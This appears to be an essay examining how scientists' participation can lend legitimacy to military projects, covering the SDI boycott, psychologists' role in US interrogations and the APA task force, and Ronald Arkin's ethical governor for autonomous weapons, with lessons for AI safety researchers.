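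In January 1988, members of the American Mathematical Society considered a motion that the society should give SDI no support because participation by universities and professional organisations "lends a spurious scientific legitimacy" to the programme. The American Mathematical Society (1991) recorded 4,034 votes in favour, 2,293 against and 719 abstentions, so 57% of all ballots supported the motion, or 64% excluding abstentions. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that nearly twice as many members voted as usually do in elections for the society's officers.

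The motion bound only people who acted for the society. Individual members could still take SDI money, as Shulman had explained before the ballot in *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds*. The motion also combined the point about legitimacy with doubts about whether SDI would work, and the society's president, G. D. Mostow, stressed those doubts and the cost when he interpreted the result. Nobody can tell how many voters accepted the claim about legitimacy.

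Three years later William Browder, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, reported on the consequences in the society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991). He wrote that the officers had taken no action, as the motion asked. Relations with military funding officers had cooled and some members had resigned in protest, though Browder linked the resignations to a second motion, which asked the society to work for a larger share of non-military funding.

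### Objections from other scientists

Arno Penzias of Bell Labs would not sign a Union of Concerned Scientists statement against SDI, although Robert Wilson, with whom he had shared a Nobel Prize, did. Penzias told Physics Today that a scientist should wait for the data, and that it would be "dishonest to use my credentials as a scientist" to judge a research programme he had not studied.

The objection is a good one, and it applies to both sides. If Penzias was right, a physicist who knew nothing about missile defence should not have let Ionson's office use their reputation either. But most physicists thought they knew enough to judge. In the random poll, which asked physicists to rate their own knowledge, only 9% said they knew little or hardly anything about SDI, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew the most.

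Jack Ruina shared the signers' concern about SDI's goals but disagreed with their method. Academics depend on one another's professional judgment for publication and promotion, and Ruina argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that colleagues who extend that judgment to "what cause is just" damage the climate for research, even if the pressure is informal. *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, a reply in The Scientist, conceded that organised resistance was bad for universities but argued that a nuclear arms race was worse. It added that SDI money was itself the product of politics and that scientists should be free to tell one another why they refused it.

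It is hard to say how much pressure people felt. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to anyone who wanted to do SDI work. Some opponents there had wanted to ban it from the campus, but he believed they gave up the idea because a ban would set a dangerous precedent. James Melcher, who distributed the pledge in MIT's engineering departments, noticed that people there avoided talking about Star Wars. He thought they were disgusted by it, though Ruina might have attributed their silence to the pledge.

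Scientists who spoke out against SDI also had reason to fear losing Pentagon funding. William Sweet reported in Physics Today that a speaker at the American Physical Society's April 1986 meeting had recalled Senate testimony by Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official. Hicks had told a committee in July 1985 that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who were outspoken in rejecting the department's aims, even for basic research. A scientist with military grants who doubted SDI could therefore expect disapproval from colleagues for taking the money and from the Pentagon for criticising the programme.

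### Did officials want the scientists' names?

Shortly before Ionson left the office in April 1988, Charles asked him whether it had been founded partly to generate support for SDI on campuses. "That's garbage, absolute garbage," Ionson replied. He had also said in 1986 that public relations was not his job.

Ionson's denial deserves some weight, because the office did pay for real research and would have needed capable scientists whether or not Congress knew of them. But Charles had asked about winning support among academics, while Gray had complained that Ionson wanted to use academics to win support in Congress. Ionson could honestly have denied the first even if he had said the second.

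Ionson's conduct also counts against him, because he claimed more of an association with universities than they had agreed to. He angered the presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford by saying that their universities belonged to consortiums for major SDI projects. The presidents answered that the members were individual researchers with contracts, or semi-autonomous centres such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

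His superior, Abrahamson, also wanted eminent scientists' endorsement, not just their labour. He said in 1986 that many of the signers were people he would like "very much to have in favor of what we're doing". SDI's scientific supporters competed for endorsements too. About 90 of them, including the physicist John Wheeler, formed a committee whose spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that thousands of scientists and engineers agreed with them.

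All this is good evidence that officials sought legitimacy as well as research from scientists. The most explicit statement comes from an opponent's account of a meeting, and no internal document has turned up showing that officials chose grant recipients for their reputation. But Gray complained publicly within about three months of the meeting, about words that some 240 people might have heard.

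People inside the secret part of the programme had the same concern. Roy Woodruff managed research on an X-ray laser at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. He resigned as associate director in October 1985 because, he said, the physicists Edward Teller and Lowell Wood had given Reagan and other leaders far too hopeful an account of the results. Woodruff explained that staying in the post "lent my personal technical credibility" to their statements. He still supported the research, but he refused to stay and lend credibility to claims that he thought were false and that their audience, perhaps a few dozen officials, could not check. It is unknown whether any of those officials had been relying on him.

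### Did refusing change the programme?

Congress gave SDI much less than Reagan wanted. For fiscal 1987 the administration asked for $4.8 billion and got $3.5 billion, a cut of 27%, according to Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*. For fiscal 1988 it got $3.9 billion. Scribner puts that year's request at $5.4 billion, the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* at $5.7 billion, and Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise* at $5.8 billion, so the cut was between 28% and 33%. Abrahamson expected the cut to have a "devastating impact". Even so, the programme received more money in 1988 than in 1987, and about four times the $980 million that missile defence research had received in 1983.

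The boycott may have contributed to the fiscal 1987 cut, since the organisers announced their totals in Washington in May 1986, a few months before that fiscal year began. But legislators had several other reasons to limit funding.

By April 1986, aides to three Democratic senators had interviewed more than 75 people involved in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and found nothing to justify officials' talk of "incredible" progress. A year later, an American Physical Society study of lasers and particle beams concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could provide an effective defence. The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* reported that the findings cast doubt on plans for early deployment, though SDI's supporters complained that the panel had gone beyond its subject. The study came too late to affect the fiscal 1987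 budget but in time for the next one.

Another was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the administration had reinterpreted to permit more testing. Scribner described many members of Congress as upset about this. Congress was also trying to restrain spending, and estimates of the full cost of a working defence ran from $100 billion to a trillion dollars. Physics Today (1987) reported that few of SDI's supporters or opponents thought it would outlast Reagan's presidency in the same form.

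People close to the decision could not tell how much the boycott had contributed to it. An SDI spokesman told Nadis in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact". Abrahamson had dismissed the opponents as a few diehards in 1985, but a year later he admitted that "we're losing a little bit" and that the campaign for signatures was having a lot of impact. A congressional aide told Nadis that scientific groups had raised an unrelenting stream of questions and that "it all adds up", but could not say how much the boycott had added. Nadis, who sympathised with the boycott, thought its precise effect might be impossible to measure.

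The pledge had little detectable effect on SDI's supply of scientists. Ionson's office received about three thousand inquiries in 1985, but many came before the pledge had spread, so they are better evidence of the money's appeal than of the boycott's failure. The spending figures are stronger evidence of that failure. In constant 1982 dollars, SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, while scientists were signing the pledge, and then fell to $101.3 million in 1987. Ionson remarked that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. His colleague Simon Worden pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research, the kind most signers did.

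The general public hardly noticed the boycott. In a CBS News and New York Times poll in January 1985, 62% of Americans said a Star Wars system could work and 23% said it could not. In November, after the first months of the pledge, the figures were 58% and 27%. When Gronlund addressed nearly 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of the boycott. Wright met a man in Philadelphia who said he had been convinced by scientists turning down money. A refusal that costs scientists money should persuade observers in this way, but this was the only example Wright could offer.

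The boycott's effect on Congress is hard to separate from the effect of criticism, because the signers refused to lend their names to SDI and attacked it in the same document. The laboratory scientists attacked SDI without boycotting it, and Senators Daniel Evans and J. Bennett Johnston sent the scientists' letter to every senator, with a note observing that it would have been far easier for the scientists to sign nothing. Some of the most damaging testimony came from people who worked on the programme and answered the Senate aides' questions frankly. If all the signers had taken the grants and criticised SDI just as loudly, Congress might have cut the programme by about as much. It might also have taken the signers less seriously, and Hicks had given them reason to expect that their grants would not last.

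The refusals probably made a well-founded technical attack on SDI somewhat more credible and helped to slow the programme's growth. There is no good evidence that they slowed it on their own, or that SDI would have received substantially more funding if the physicists had criticised it without boycotting it.

Physicists also had the advantage of being able to challenge the programme on scientific grounds. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, examines how its organisers moved between scientific and political argument. They could do this easily because the programme's political promise rested on a claim about physics. Sheldon Glashow of Harvard told Physics Today that his colleagues took the idea of a foolproof defence as an insult to their scientific judgment more than to their morals. AI researchers who want to boycott military work may lack the physicists' advantage, because the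 case for banning autonomous weapons depends much less on whether the weapons work.

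## Psychologists at Guantánamo and the legal use of professional presence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US government lawyers cited the presence of health professionals at harsh interrogations to help show that the interrogations were lawful. The physicists who boycotted Star Wars had worried that their names would help the programme, but the lawyers' argument did not require the professionals to be named.

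### Health professionals in the torture memos

The US law against torture covers acts specifically intended to cause severe physical or mental pain. In the summer of 2002 the CIA wanted to use ten techniques, including sleep deprivation, confinement in a small box and waterboarding, on a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah. It asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, whether they were legal. The office's reply, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), concluded that all ten were lawful.

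The lawyers relied on health professionals in two arguments. They wrote that "the constant presence of personnel with medical training", who could stop the interrogation, indicated that the CIA did not intend to cause severe physical pain. For mental pain to count as torture, the law required "prolonged mental harm". The lawyers accepted that waterboarding was a threat of imminent death, but argued that interrogators who honestly believed it would do no lasting harm could not be guilty of torture. Interrogators could show this honest belief by relying on experts, and the CIA had consulted psychologists who knew of no long-term problems from the techniques. The CIA also had figures from a military course that uses similar treatment to teach troops to resist interrogation. The Air Force had withdrawn only 0.14% of 26,829 trainees for psychological reasons.

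By May 2005 the lawyers were relying more heavily on health professionals. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques* (2005) called the involvement of medical and psychological staff "particularly noteworthy for purposes of our analysis". These staff examined each detainee before interrogators used a technique, and could stop it. The lawyers again found the techniques lawful, but on conditions that included continued medical and psychological monitoring.

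The lawyers also conceded that trainees know their ordeal is only training, so their experience is a limited guide to a prisoner's, and that medical staff have sometimes helped torturers, for example by keeping victims conscious. They quoted the CIA's inspector general, who had found that the agency's medical office was "neither consulted nor involved" when officials first weighed the risks of the techniques, even though the Justice Department had counted medical staff as a safeguard in 2002.

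It is hard to know whether the lawyers would have reached a different conclusion without the health professionals. The lawyers had other arguments, such as that interrogators would push the prisoner against a flexible false wall, and lawyers who wanted to approve the techniques might have found more. But the 2005 opinion would not have covered an unmonitored interrogation.

This kind of legitimization works differently from implied endorsement. Secrecy did not prevent it, because the intended audience was a small group of officials who wanted to know that they were acting within the law. Explaining that the monitors were there only to reduce harm might help with a legislator, but it would not have helped with a lawyer, because a monitor who sincerely wants to protect the prisoner is better evidence that the CIA is avoiding severe pain than one who doesn't care.

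Some of that credit is deserved if the monitor actually stops interrogations. But she is there to keep the pain below the level lawyers call severe, and her presence helps justify everything below it. Doctors who attend executions by lethal injection face a similar problem.

A written opinion on ethics can have the same effect. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2003 case in which some people inside the CIA protested that a contract psychologist, James Mitchell, was acting unethically by taking part in interrogations. Another psychologist, Melvin Gravitz, wrote an opinion that the profession's ethics code should be interpreted "flexibly", with weight given to the duty to protect the nation. The investigators learned that this opinion allowed Mitchell to continue.

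### "Safe, legal, ethical, and effective"

Hoffman and his colleagues were lawyers hired by the American Psychological Association to investigate its own dealings with the government. They interviewed 148 people and read years of internal email. Most of their findings concerned the military, which ran its own interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and employed psychologists there to advise the interrogators.

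In November 2004 the New York Times reported on a leaked Red Cross document alleging that psychologists at Guantánamo had been involved in coercion "tantamount to torture". Within days the association's leaders were discussing a task force on ethics and national security. They received 111 nominations, about 70% of them for people outside the military and government. Of the nine voting members they chose, five worked for the Defense Department and a sixth was one of its contractors.

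Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, had recommended five of those six in a letter to the association. Her husband, Russ Newman, was one of the association's most powerful executives and spoke forcefully at the task force's meeting, but nobody disclosed the conflict of interest.

The task force's best-known phrase also came from the military. Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist and task force member, proposed that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", wording he and Dunivin had put in a draft Army policy. The Guantanamo Bay Detention Hospital's *Detention Medical Interface with Behavioral Science Consultation Team* (2005), a procedure dated 15 February, used the same four words four months before the task force met.

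The American Psychological Association's task force finished its work in three days in June. Its *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) bars psychologists from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and requires them to report it if they learn of it. But it allows them to advise interrogators, and describes them as being in "a unique position" to help keep interrogations safe and ethical.

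The report does not define these limits. Michael Wessells, a Columbia University professor and one of the three voting members from outside the Defense Department, wanted to use definitions from the Geneva Conventions. The military members replied that they could not accept limits stricter than US law. Wessells then asked for guidance on particular techniques, such as stress positions and sleep deprivation, and lost that argument too. An early draft had included an instruction that psychologists not advise on techniques that cause psychological distress, with a broad exception for preventing violence. Banks replaced that instruction by hand with a reminder that the prisoner might be innocent and might know nothing useful.

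Wessells approved the report because Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, promised a casebook with specific examples within about six months. When the casebook had not appeared by January 2006, Wessells resigned. Behnke finally wrote a 30-page document in 2011 and told colleagues that he planned to post it online "quietly, very quietly".

In the meantime, Behnke and other leaders had repeatedly cited the approval of Wessells and the other two outsiders as proof that the report was more than the Pentagon's view. Wessells had lent his credibility on a condition that nobody enforced. All three outsiders later acknowledged to the investigators that a formal dissent might have made a difference.

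### What the emails revealed

The evidence that officials wanted the profession's approval is much better here than for Star Wars, because it includes their own emails. Banks wrote to Behnke that the Army's surgeon general would soon appear before the Senate, and that having the association's support "will mean a lot". An association staff member told colleagues that an assistant to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would be waiting by the fax machine for the report.

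The association's board adopted the report as official policy in less than a week by declaring an emergency. Its president, Ronald Levant, told the board the emergency was that psychology was "getting pretty well trashed in the media". When the New York Times then called the report vague, Levant replied in a letter Behnke had drafted that the report contained "strict ethical guidelines".

For at least three years, Behnke regularly showed Banks the association's statements on interrogation before issuing them, and told him that "discretion about prior review is essential". He also helped Banks write a letter from the military side to the association's president. From 2006 he taught ethics on the Army's training course for interrogation psychologists, without telling the board.

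Hoffman and colleagues concluded that association officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethics rules loose. They thought the main motive was to please the department, which employs many psychologists and pays for much of their research. The officials also wanted good publicity and more work for the profession.

The investigators found no evidence that these officials knew about the CIA's programme of harsh interrogation, though the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out more. The investigators also found no sign that the association's officials had considered supplying the monitors on whom the Justice Department's reasoning depended, although some critics had suspected that the association wanted to do so. The lawyers and the task force both used psychologists' presence, but apparently not as part of a common plan.

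The Pentagon made lasting use of the association's approval by attaching the whole task force report to its policy on psychologists in interrogations, where it remained in the 2013 version. That doesn't show that the approval led anyone to interrogate prisoners more harshly. The Army had already drafted its policy and might have gone ahead even if the association had said no. Hoffman and colleagues raise the possibility that a firm refusal might have put pressure on the government to change course.

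### The military psychologists' reply

Banks, Dunivin, Newman and Larry James, an Army colonel who also served on the task force, reject these findings. The Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report* collects their replies. In October 2015 they called the investigation "a rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief". They complained mainly that it left out the "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines that governed interrogations when the task force met.

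The society, a division of the association, set up its own task force, which also questioned the report's accuracy and completeness. In 2016 the association rehired Hoffman to consider these objections, and former chairs of its ethics committee complained that this created a conflict of interest.

Three retired military psychologists sued for defamation over Hoffman's report. In *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld a local law that protects public debate from lawsuits meant to suppress it. The court was deciding whether the city's council had the power to pass the law, and it did not rule on the report's accuracy.

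If the guidelines were as strict as the psychologists say, the association did less harm by deferring to them than Hoffman and colleagues imply. The investigators disagree, saying that military guidance at the time did not rule out stress positions or sleep deprivation. But even if the guidelines were very strict, the emails about publicity and prior review would still be the most important evidence on legitimization, because officials can seek a profession's approval for good rules as well as bad ones.

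The psychologists' other defence is that they prevented abuse. Interrogators with complete control over a prisoner tend to treat the prisoner more and more harshly, which Banks and others call "behavioral drift". A psychologist watching can notice this and intervene, as psychologists do in the military's resistance training.

Hoffman and colleagues agreed that psychologists might be good at this. But the formula also required interrogations to be effective, so the same psychologist had to both restrain the interrogator and help him get answers. In training, by contrast, nobody fears that an attack will succeed if the "prisoner" stays silent. The investigators thought the arrangement might work with some psychologists and fail with others. They added that the task force could have limited psychologists to watching if safety had been the only aim, which neither the association nor the Pentagon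 wanted.

In 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel reported that medical and psychological staff had stopped the CIA from using interrogation techniques on some detainees and had refused to clear other detainees for some or all of the techniques. If this is true, the staff spared some prisoners real suffering, but the lawyers relied largely on what the CIA told them.

Olson, Soldz and Davis (2008), in *The ethics of interrogation and the American Psychological Association*, point instead to the leaked log of an interrogation at Guantánamo. A psychologist, John Leso, called for the prisoner, Mohammed al-Qahtani, to be kept awake. Leso also had him put in a swivel chair to stop him from coping by staring at one spot on the wall. Leso's name tends not to appear in the parts of the log that describe the most extreme treatment.

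Leso's conduct refutes the idea that a psychologist's presence makes an interrogation safe, but it doesn't show whether psychologists reduced abuse overall. A log of what interrogators did would probably not include anything a psychologist had talked them out of beforehand.

### What happened when the professions refused

Psychiatrists took a different position from psychologists. Levant and the president of the American Psychiatric Association, Steven Sharfstein, visited Guantánamo in October 2005 and discussed it with military officials afterwards. According to Psychiatric News' *Report Details Psychology Association's Role In Interrogation*, Levant said that psychologists could take part in interrogations as long as there was no torture, while Sharfstein thought it ethically problematic for doctors to take part at all.

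In the spring of 2006 the psychiatric association told its members not to take part directly in interrogations, which ruled out suggesting questions or being in the room. A few weeks later, on 6 June, the Pentagon announced that it would use psychologists rather than psychiatrists to advise interrogators. Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* (2006) reported that William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, cited the two associations' different positions as one reason. Psychiatrists could still be assigned if no psychologist was available.

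Psychologists took on work that psychiatrists had refused, but the timing makes the refusal look more influential than it was. The Army had been working on its policy since at least early 2005, from a draft by Banks and Dunivin, both psychologists, who might have favoured their own profession anyway. Still, the refusal did not stop the interrogations, and it made the psychologists' approval more valuable. Hoffman and colleagues found that psychological association officials had hoped their support would keep the lead role from going to psychiatrists, and that they celebrated when psychologists got it.

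In 2008 members of the psychological association tried to change its position by voting that psychologists may not work where people are held in violation of international law or the US Constitution. James later assured military colleagues that the vote would have no practical effect. The association had put the word "unlawful" in the resolution's title, and the Pentagon had just declared that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions.

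The association adopted a stronger ban after Hoffman's report. On 7 August 2015 its council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The new rules also barred them from treating detainees at places the United Nations considered in breach of human rights law, including Guantánamo.

This time the Pentagon gave way. Risen (2016) reported in *U.S. curbs psychologists at Guantanamo* that General John Kelly, whose command oversaw the prison, withdrew psychologists from work with detainees that December. Many states use the association's ethics code when they license psychologists, and Kelly did not want his staff to lose their licences. He acted before the association asked for comments on wording that would make the ban enforceable under its code.

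In January 2016 the Pentagon asked the association to reconsider its ban. Roll Call's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* reported that Brad Carson, a senior defense official, had objected to the "blanket prohibition". The request shows that the Pentagon cared about losing psychologists, but not whether it missed their skills or their profession's approval. In 2018 the association's council kept the ban in place, rejecting a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees at sites like Guantánamo again.

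The withdrawal may have had very little effect on the Pentagon. President Barack Obama had ended the harsh interrogation programmes in 2009, and a military spokesperson told Risen that no interrogations were taking place at Guantánamo, only interviews that detainees had asked for. Only six psychologists served there at a time. Nobody knows whether Kelly would have given the same order in 2003, when the government was desperate for information about the next attack. The job also still exists on paper, in a Department of Defense instruction that sets out the qualifications of the behavioral science consultants who support interrogations.

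Some of the harm fell on detainees, because the psychologists had to leave the prison's mental health unit, where psychiatrists, nurses and medics took over. Risen did not report whether care got worse, but any detainee who had come to trust a psychologist would have had to start again with someone else. This harm was avoidable. The psychiatrists had banned participation in interrogations but not treatment, so they could step in when the psychologists left.

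### The comparison with AI safety researchers

Military lawyers could use AI safety researchers much as the Justice Department used health professionals. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, investigators might ask whether the commander had good reason to trust it. The commander's lawyers could answer that safety researchers had tested the weapon and had the power to hold it back. The argument would be weaker in the initial legal review of a weapon, which mainly concerns what the weapon does, whereas the law on torture depends heavily on intent. No published legal opinion is known to have relied on AI safety researchers in this way, but such an opinion could be secret, as the interrogation opinions were at first.

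A researcher whom the Pentagon pays to make a targeting system both safer and more useful faces much the same conflict as a psychologist who had to protect a prisoner and help question him. Researchers who join a panel on military AI principles can also learn from Wessells, who might have done better to insist on specific examples before approving the report, or to publish a dissent.

The threat that persuaded Kelly has no equivalent in AI. Safety researchers have no licence to lose, no single professional body and no enforceable code, so one who ignored a collective refusal would risk little more than their reputation and perhaps some job prospects. The Pentagon could also replace researchers who refused more easily than it could replace psychologists, because it can hire anyone with the right skills. Even in psychology, Jean Maria Arrigo, one of the outsiders on the task force, asked whether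 a professional association could enforce ethical rules on classified work.

But the lack of a licence also makes AI researchers less useful as legal cover. The Justice Department could refer to "personnel with medical training" without naming anyone, because people know roughly what a doctor is qualified to judge. AI safety has no comparable qualification, so a lawyer would have to explain who the researchers were, what they had tested and why anyone should trust their judgment.

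## How safety and ethics work can make military AI seem normal

Researchers can help a weapon gain acceptance by changing what people argue about, and they don't have to be present when it is used, as health professionals had to be for the lawyers who defended harsh interrogations. As a weapon becomes ordinary, people stop asking whether anyone should build it and start asking how accurate it is, who supervises it and what tests it has passed. Safety and ethics researchers specialise in questions like these, so critics fear that their work speeds up normalization even when it is honest and nobody uses their names to promote the weapon.

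People can ask both how weapons behave and whether they should exist. A diplomat may want a ban on autonomous weapons and still want to know how often existing ones hit the wrong target. The critics are right only if discussion of the first question displaces discussion of the second.

### The precedent in the laws of war

International lawyers have argued for decades about whether rules meant to restrain war also help legitimize it. In *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994), Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand reviewed the history of the laws of war and concluded that the governments that wrote them had put military necessity first, so armies gave up little that they wanted to do and could call the rest lawful. In a companion article on the 1991 Gulf War, they argued that the bombing of Iraq could pass for exceptionally lawful even though it wrecked the power stations that civilians depended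 on for clean water.

In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn argued more broadly that after the Vietnam War, and especially after September 2001, American lawyers and activists fought over how the United States waged war and neglected whether it should. Obama ended harsh interrogations but expanded drone strikes, which put few Americans at risk and which his lawyers took care to justify. Moyn thinks a war fought this way provokes so little protest that it can continue indefinitely. He doesn't want crueller wars, but he fears that people who succeed in making war more humane stop trying to prevent it.

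The angriest reply to Moyn defended Michael Ratner, a lawyer who led early challenges to detention at Guantánamo. Moyn had suggested that Ratner's work helped make endless war respectable. Joseph Margulies and Baher Azmy answered in *The Humanity of Michael Ratner, The Fabrications of Samuel Moyn* (2021) that Ratner had opposed the wars as well as the abuses. If they are right, Ratner is a poor example of someone whose concern for humane treatment displaced his concern for peace.

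There are other reasons to doubt the thesis. The United States has had no draft since 1973, fights far from home, and loses few soldiers. Any of these could explain why Americans tolerate long wars, however humane or brutal the fighting. Jochnick and Normand must also account for the prisoners and wounded soldiers who survived because an army followed the rules. War remained common as it became more regulated, but we can't tell from this history how much war there would have been without the regulation.

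Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, applies a similar argument to drones in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*. She says a drone strike may be slightly more precise than an older kind of attack, but governments that find it convenient will use force more often. If a new weapon cuts civilian deaths per strike by 40%, total deaths rise once the number of strikes grows by more than about 67%. Schwarz says that a decade of drone warfare did not necessarily reduce civilian casualties, but she gives no figures. Even with good figures, nobody could count the attacks a government would have ordered without drones.

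### A conscience for armed robots

In 2006 the US Army Research Office began paying Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to work on the ethics of lethal robots. Arkin (2009) told the Army in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that he aimed to find out what people thought of such robots and to build an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war. The programme number on the report's cover appears to put the grant in budget category 6.1, the basic research category that AICRAFT's defenders found reassuring.

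Arkin told The New York Times in 2008 that his hypothesis was that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do now. The publisher of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, his account of the project, quotes the remark to promote the book.

The main component of the conscience was an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sat between the software that decided what the robot should do and the controls that would make it act. When the software proposed to fire, the governor ran through a series of checks:

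1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Does the attack break any prohibition in the laws of war or the orders for the mission? A single violation stops it.
3. Does at least one order require the robot to use force? If not, it holds fire.
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would keep the expected damage within the limit for a target of this importance?

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one test, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor tried different weapons and release points until it found a combination that would spare both buildings, then approved a strike that might kill the people in the taxi.

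A human commander might make the same choice about the taxi and leave no record of the reasoning, whereas the governor's rules can be inspected. But somebody has to fill in a table of how much harm to civilians is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. People who debate the numbers in that table have already accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine may apply them.

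The simulation also left out the hardest part, since the team made up the weapons' damage figures and assumed that the robot could tell soldiers from civilians. Anyone who heard only that Georgia Tech had built an ethical governor for armed robots could easily think the technology was more advanced than it was.

In Arkin's opinion survey, 56% of respondents disagreed with letting an autonomous robot take human life, and 69% expected robots to make wars easier to start. Two-thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But one might expect people who like technology to object less than others.

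Arkin's report to the Army on the survey is a small but clear example of the change that critics fear. Most respondents objected to robots that kill, and they found robots most acceptable for reconnaissance and least acceptable for crowd control. Arkin presented these answers as guidance on where to use robots, saying the survey would help the military "judiciously determine its most effective and appropriate usage" of robotic weapons.

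Arkin presented his ideas to people who could influence military policy. His report lists 26 talks, including one to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots and another at a workshop for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He also spoke to philosophers and Methodists. In March 2014 he presented his work at an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross convened and recorded in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). Robohub's *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* (2014) reported that he opened a CCW meeting two months later by debating Sharkey, a roboticist who took the opposing side.

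In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a talk to a defence industry association, Arkin (2014) listed DARPA, the Army and the Navy among his past funders, so he was not the kind of sceptic whose name should carry the most weight with a legislator. The talk also doesn't show that anyone in the audience changed their mind. If he made armed robots seem more normal, he probably did so by giving people a respectable question to discuss.

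### Did the United States borrow his argument?

In April 2018 American diplomats told other CCW members that autonomous technology could protect civilians. Their working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), is so similar to Arkin's work that he may have influenced it. It makes points similar to some, but not all, of his reasons for thinking that robots could outperform soldiers.

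| Arkin's reason | Closest American argument |
|---|---|
| A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure | Robots keep soldiers out of danger, so they need to fire less in self-defence |
| Robots will have better sensors than humans | Sensors help weapons find their targets and locate enemy fire |
| Robots need not feel fear or anger | None |
| Robots need not distort new information to fit what they expect | None |
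| Robots can combine more information, faster | AI can search surveillance video and help commanders notice civilians |
| Robots can watch soldiers and report their crimes | None |

The American paper also covers features missing from Arkin's list, such as ammunition that destroys itself if it misses and software that predicts how much damage a strike will do. Its footnotes cite weapons manufacturers, Pentagon documents and news reports, but never Arkin, and the paper doesn't mention an ethical governor.

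The argument about self-defence is the one most likely to have been borrowed from Arkin, but the resemblance is loose. Arkin imagined an armed robot that would risk its own destruction to avoid shooting a civilian. The United States wrote mainly about using robots to scout ahead of a patrol, so that soldiers would not have to react to an ambush. A scouting robot needn't be armed. The footnote refers to an Army robotics strategy.

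Arkin could have influenced the American paper even though it doesn't cite him. Government delegations had heard him in 2014, and he had repeated his list in UNODA (2017), a volume that the UN's disarmament office published five months before the paper. But American officials could have written the paper even if Arkin had never taken the Army's money. Its main argument is that accurate weapons let militaries use fewer and smaller bombs, and its best-known example is a bridge in Vietnam that survived years of bombing until laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

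Arkin and the diplomats also make autonomous weapons look ordinary by listing them with familiar ones. Self-destructing ammunition and damage-prediction software don't select anyone to attack, so supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons don't need to object to them. Arkin listed anti-tank mines and Patriot missiles as autonomous systems that already exist, and concluded that "the horse is out of the barn". Some of the examples are fair, though. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets does select and attack targets, so supporters of a ban have to say whether they would forbid it.

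The diplomats concluded that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. They used the good performance of some weapons to argue against prohibiting others.

The ethicist Wendell Wallach objected to similar reasoning about land mines in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He was responding to a suggestion that cameras and software could make mines safer by distinguishing children from adults. Wallach thought it would be a major setback to create the illusion that computers could make such weapons acceptable. But the land mine treaty, which he cited as a success, suggests that the critics' fear can be exaggerated. The states that joined it banned anti-personnel mines, even those that switch themselves off, instead of settling for safer designs.

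### Arkin's defence

Arkin has a serious answer to the charge that he made killing machines respectable. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (July 2013), he argued that soldiers have always committed atrocities and that laws and training have not stopped them. If robots could do better, he argued, they would save civilians, and there might even be a "moral imperative" to use them. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had taken a similar view of precision-guided bombs in cities, yet wanted to ban lethal robots before anyone knew whether they would protect civilians better.

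He also limited his claims more carefully than his critics sometimes suggest. He called his research "baby-steps" and said that peace is always preferable to war. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and did not oppose a ban in principle, though he thought it premature and probably unenforceable. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he argued against robot armies because people need to be present at war to understand how horrible it can be. In 2017 he still thought ethical software might not be ready for the battlefield for another decade or two.

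The defence succeeds against anyone who would reject a robot even if it killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do and had no other bad effects. It is weaker against Schwarz's concerns about those other effects. Arkin acknowledged the objection that robots could make it easier to start a war, as most respondents to his own survey expected, but said only that he had answered it elsewhere. Even if robots behaved better than soldiers in each battle, they could do more harm overall if governments fought more battles.

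He also wrote that lethal autonomous systems appeared inevitable, except perhaps if international law prohibited them. A reader who accepts this is left to discuss only how well the systems behave.

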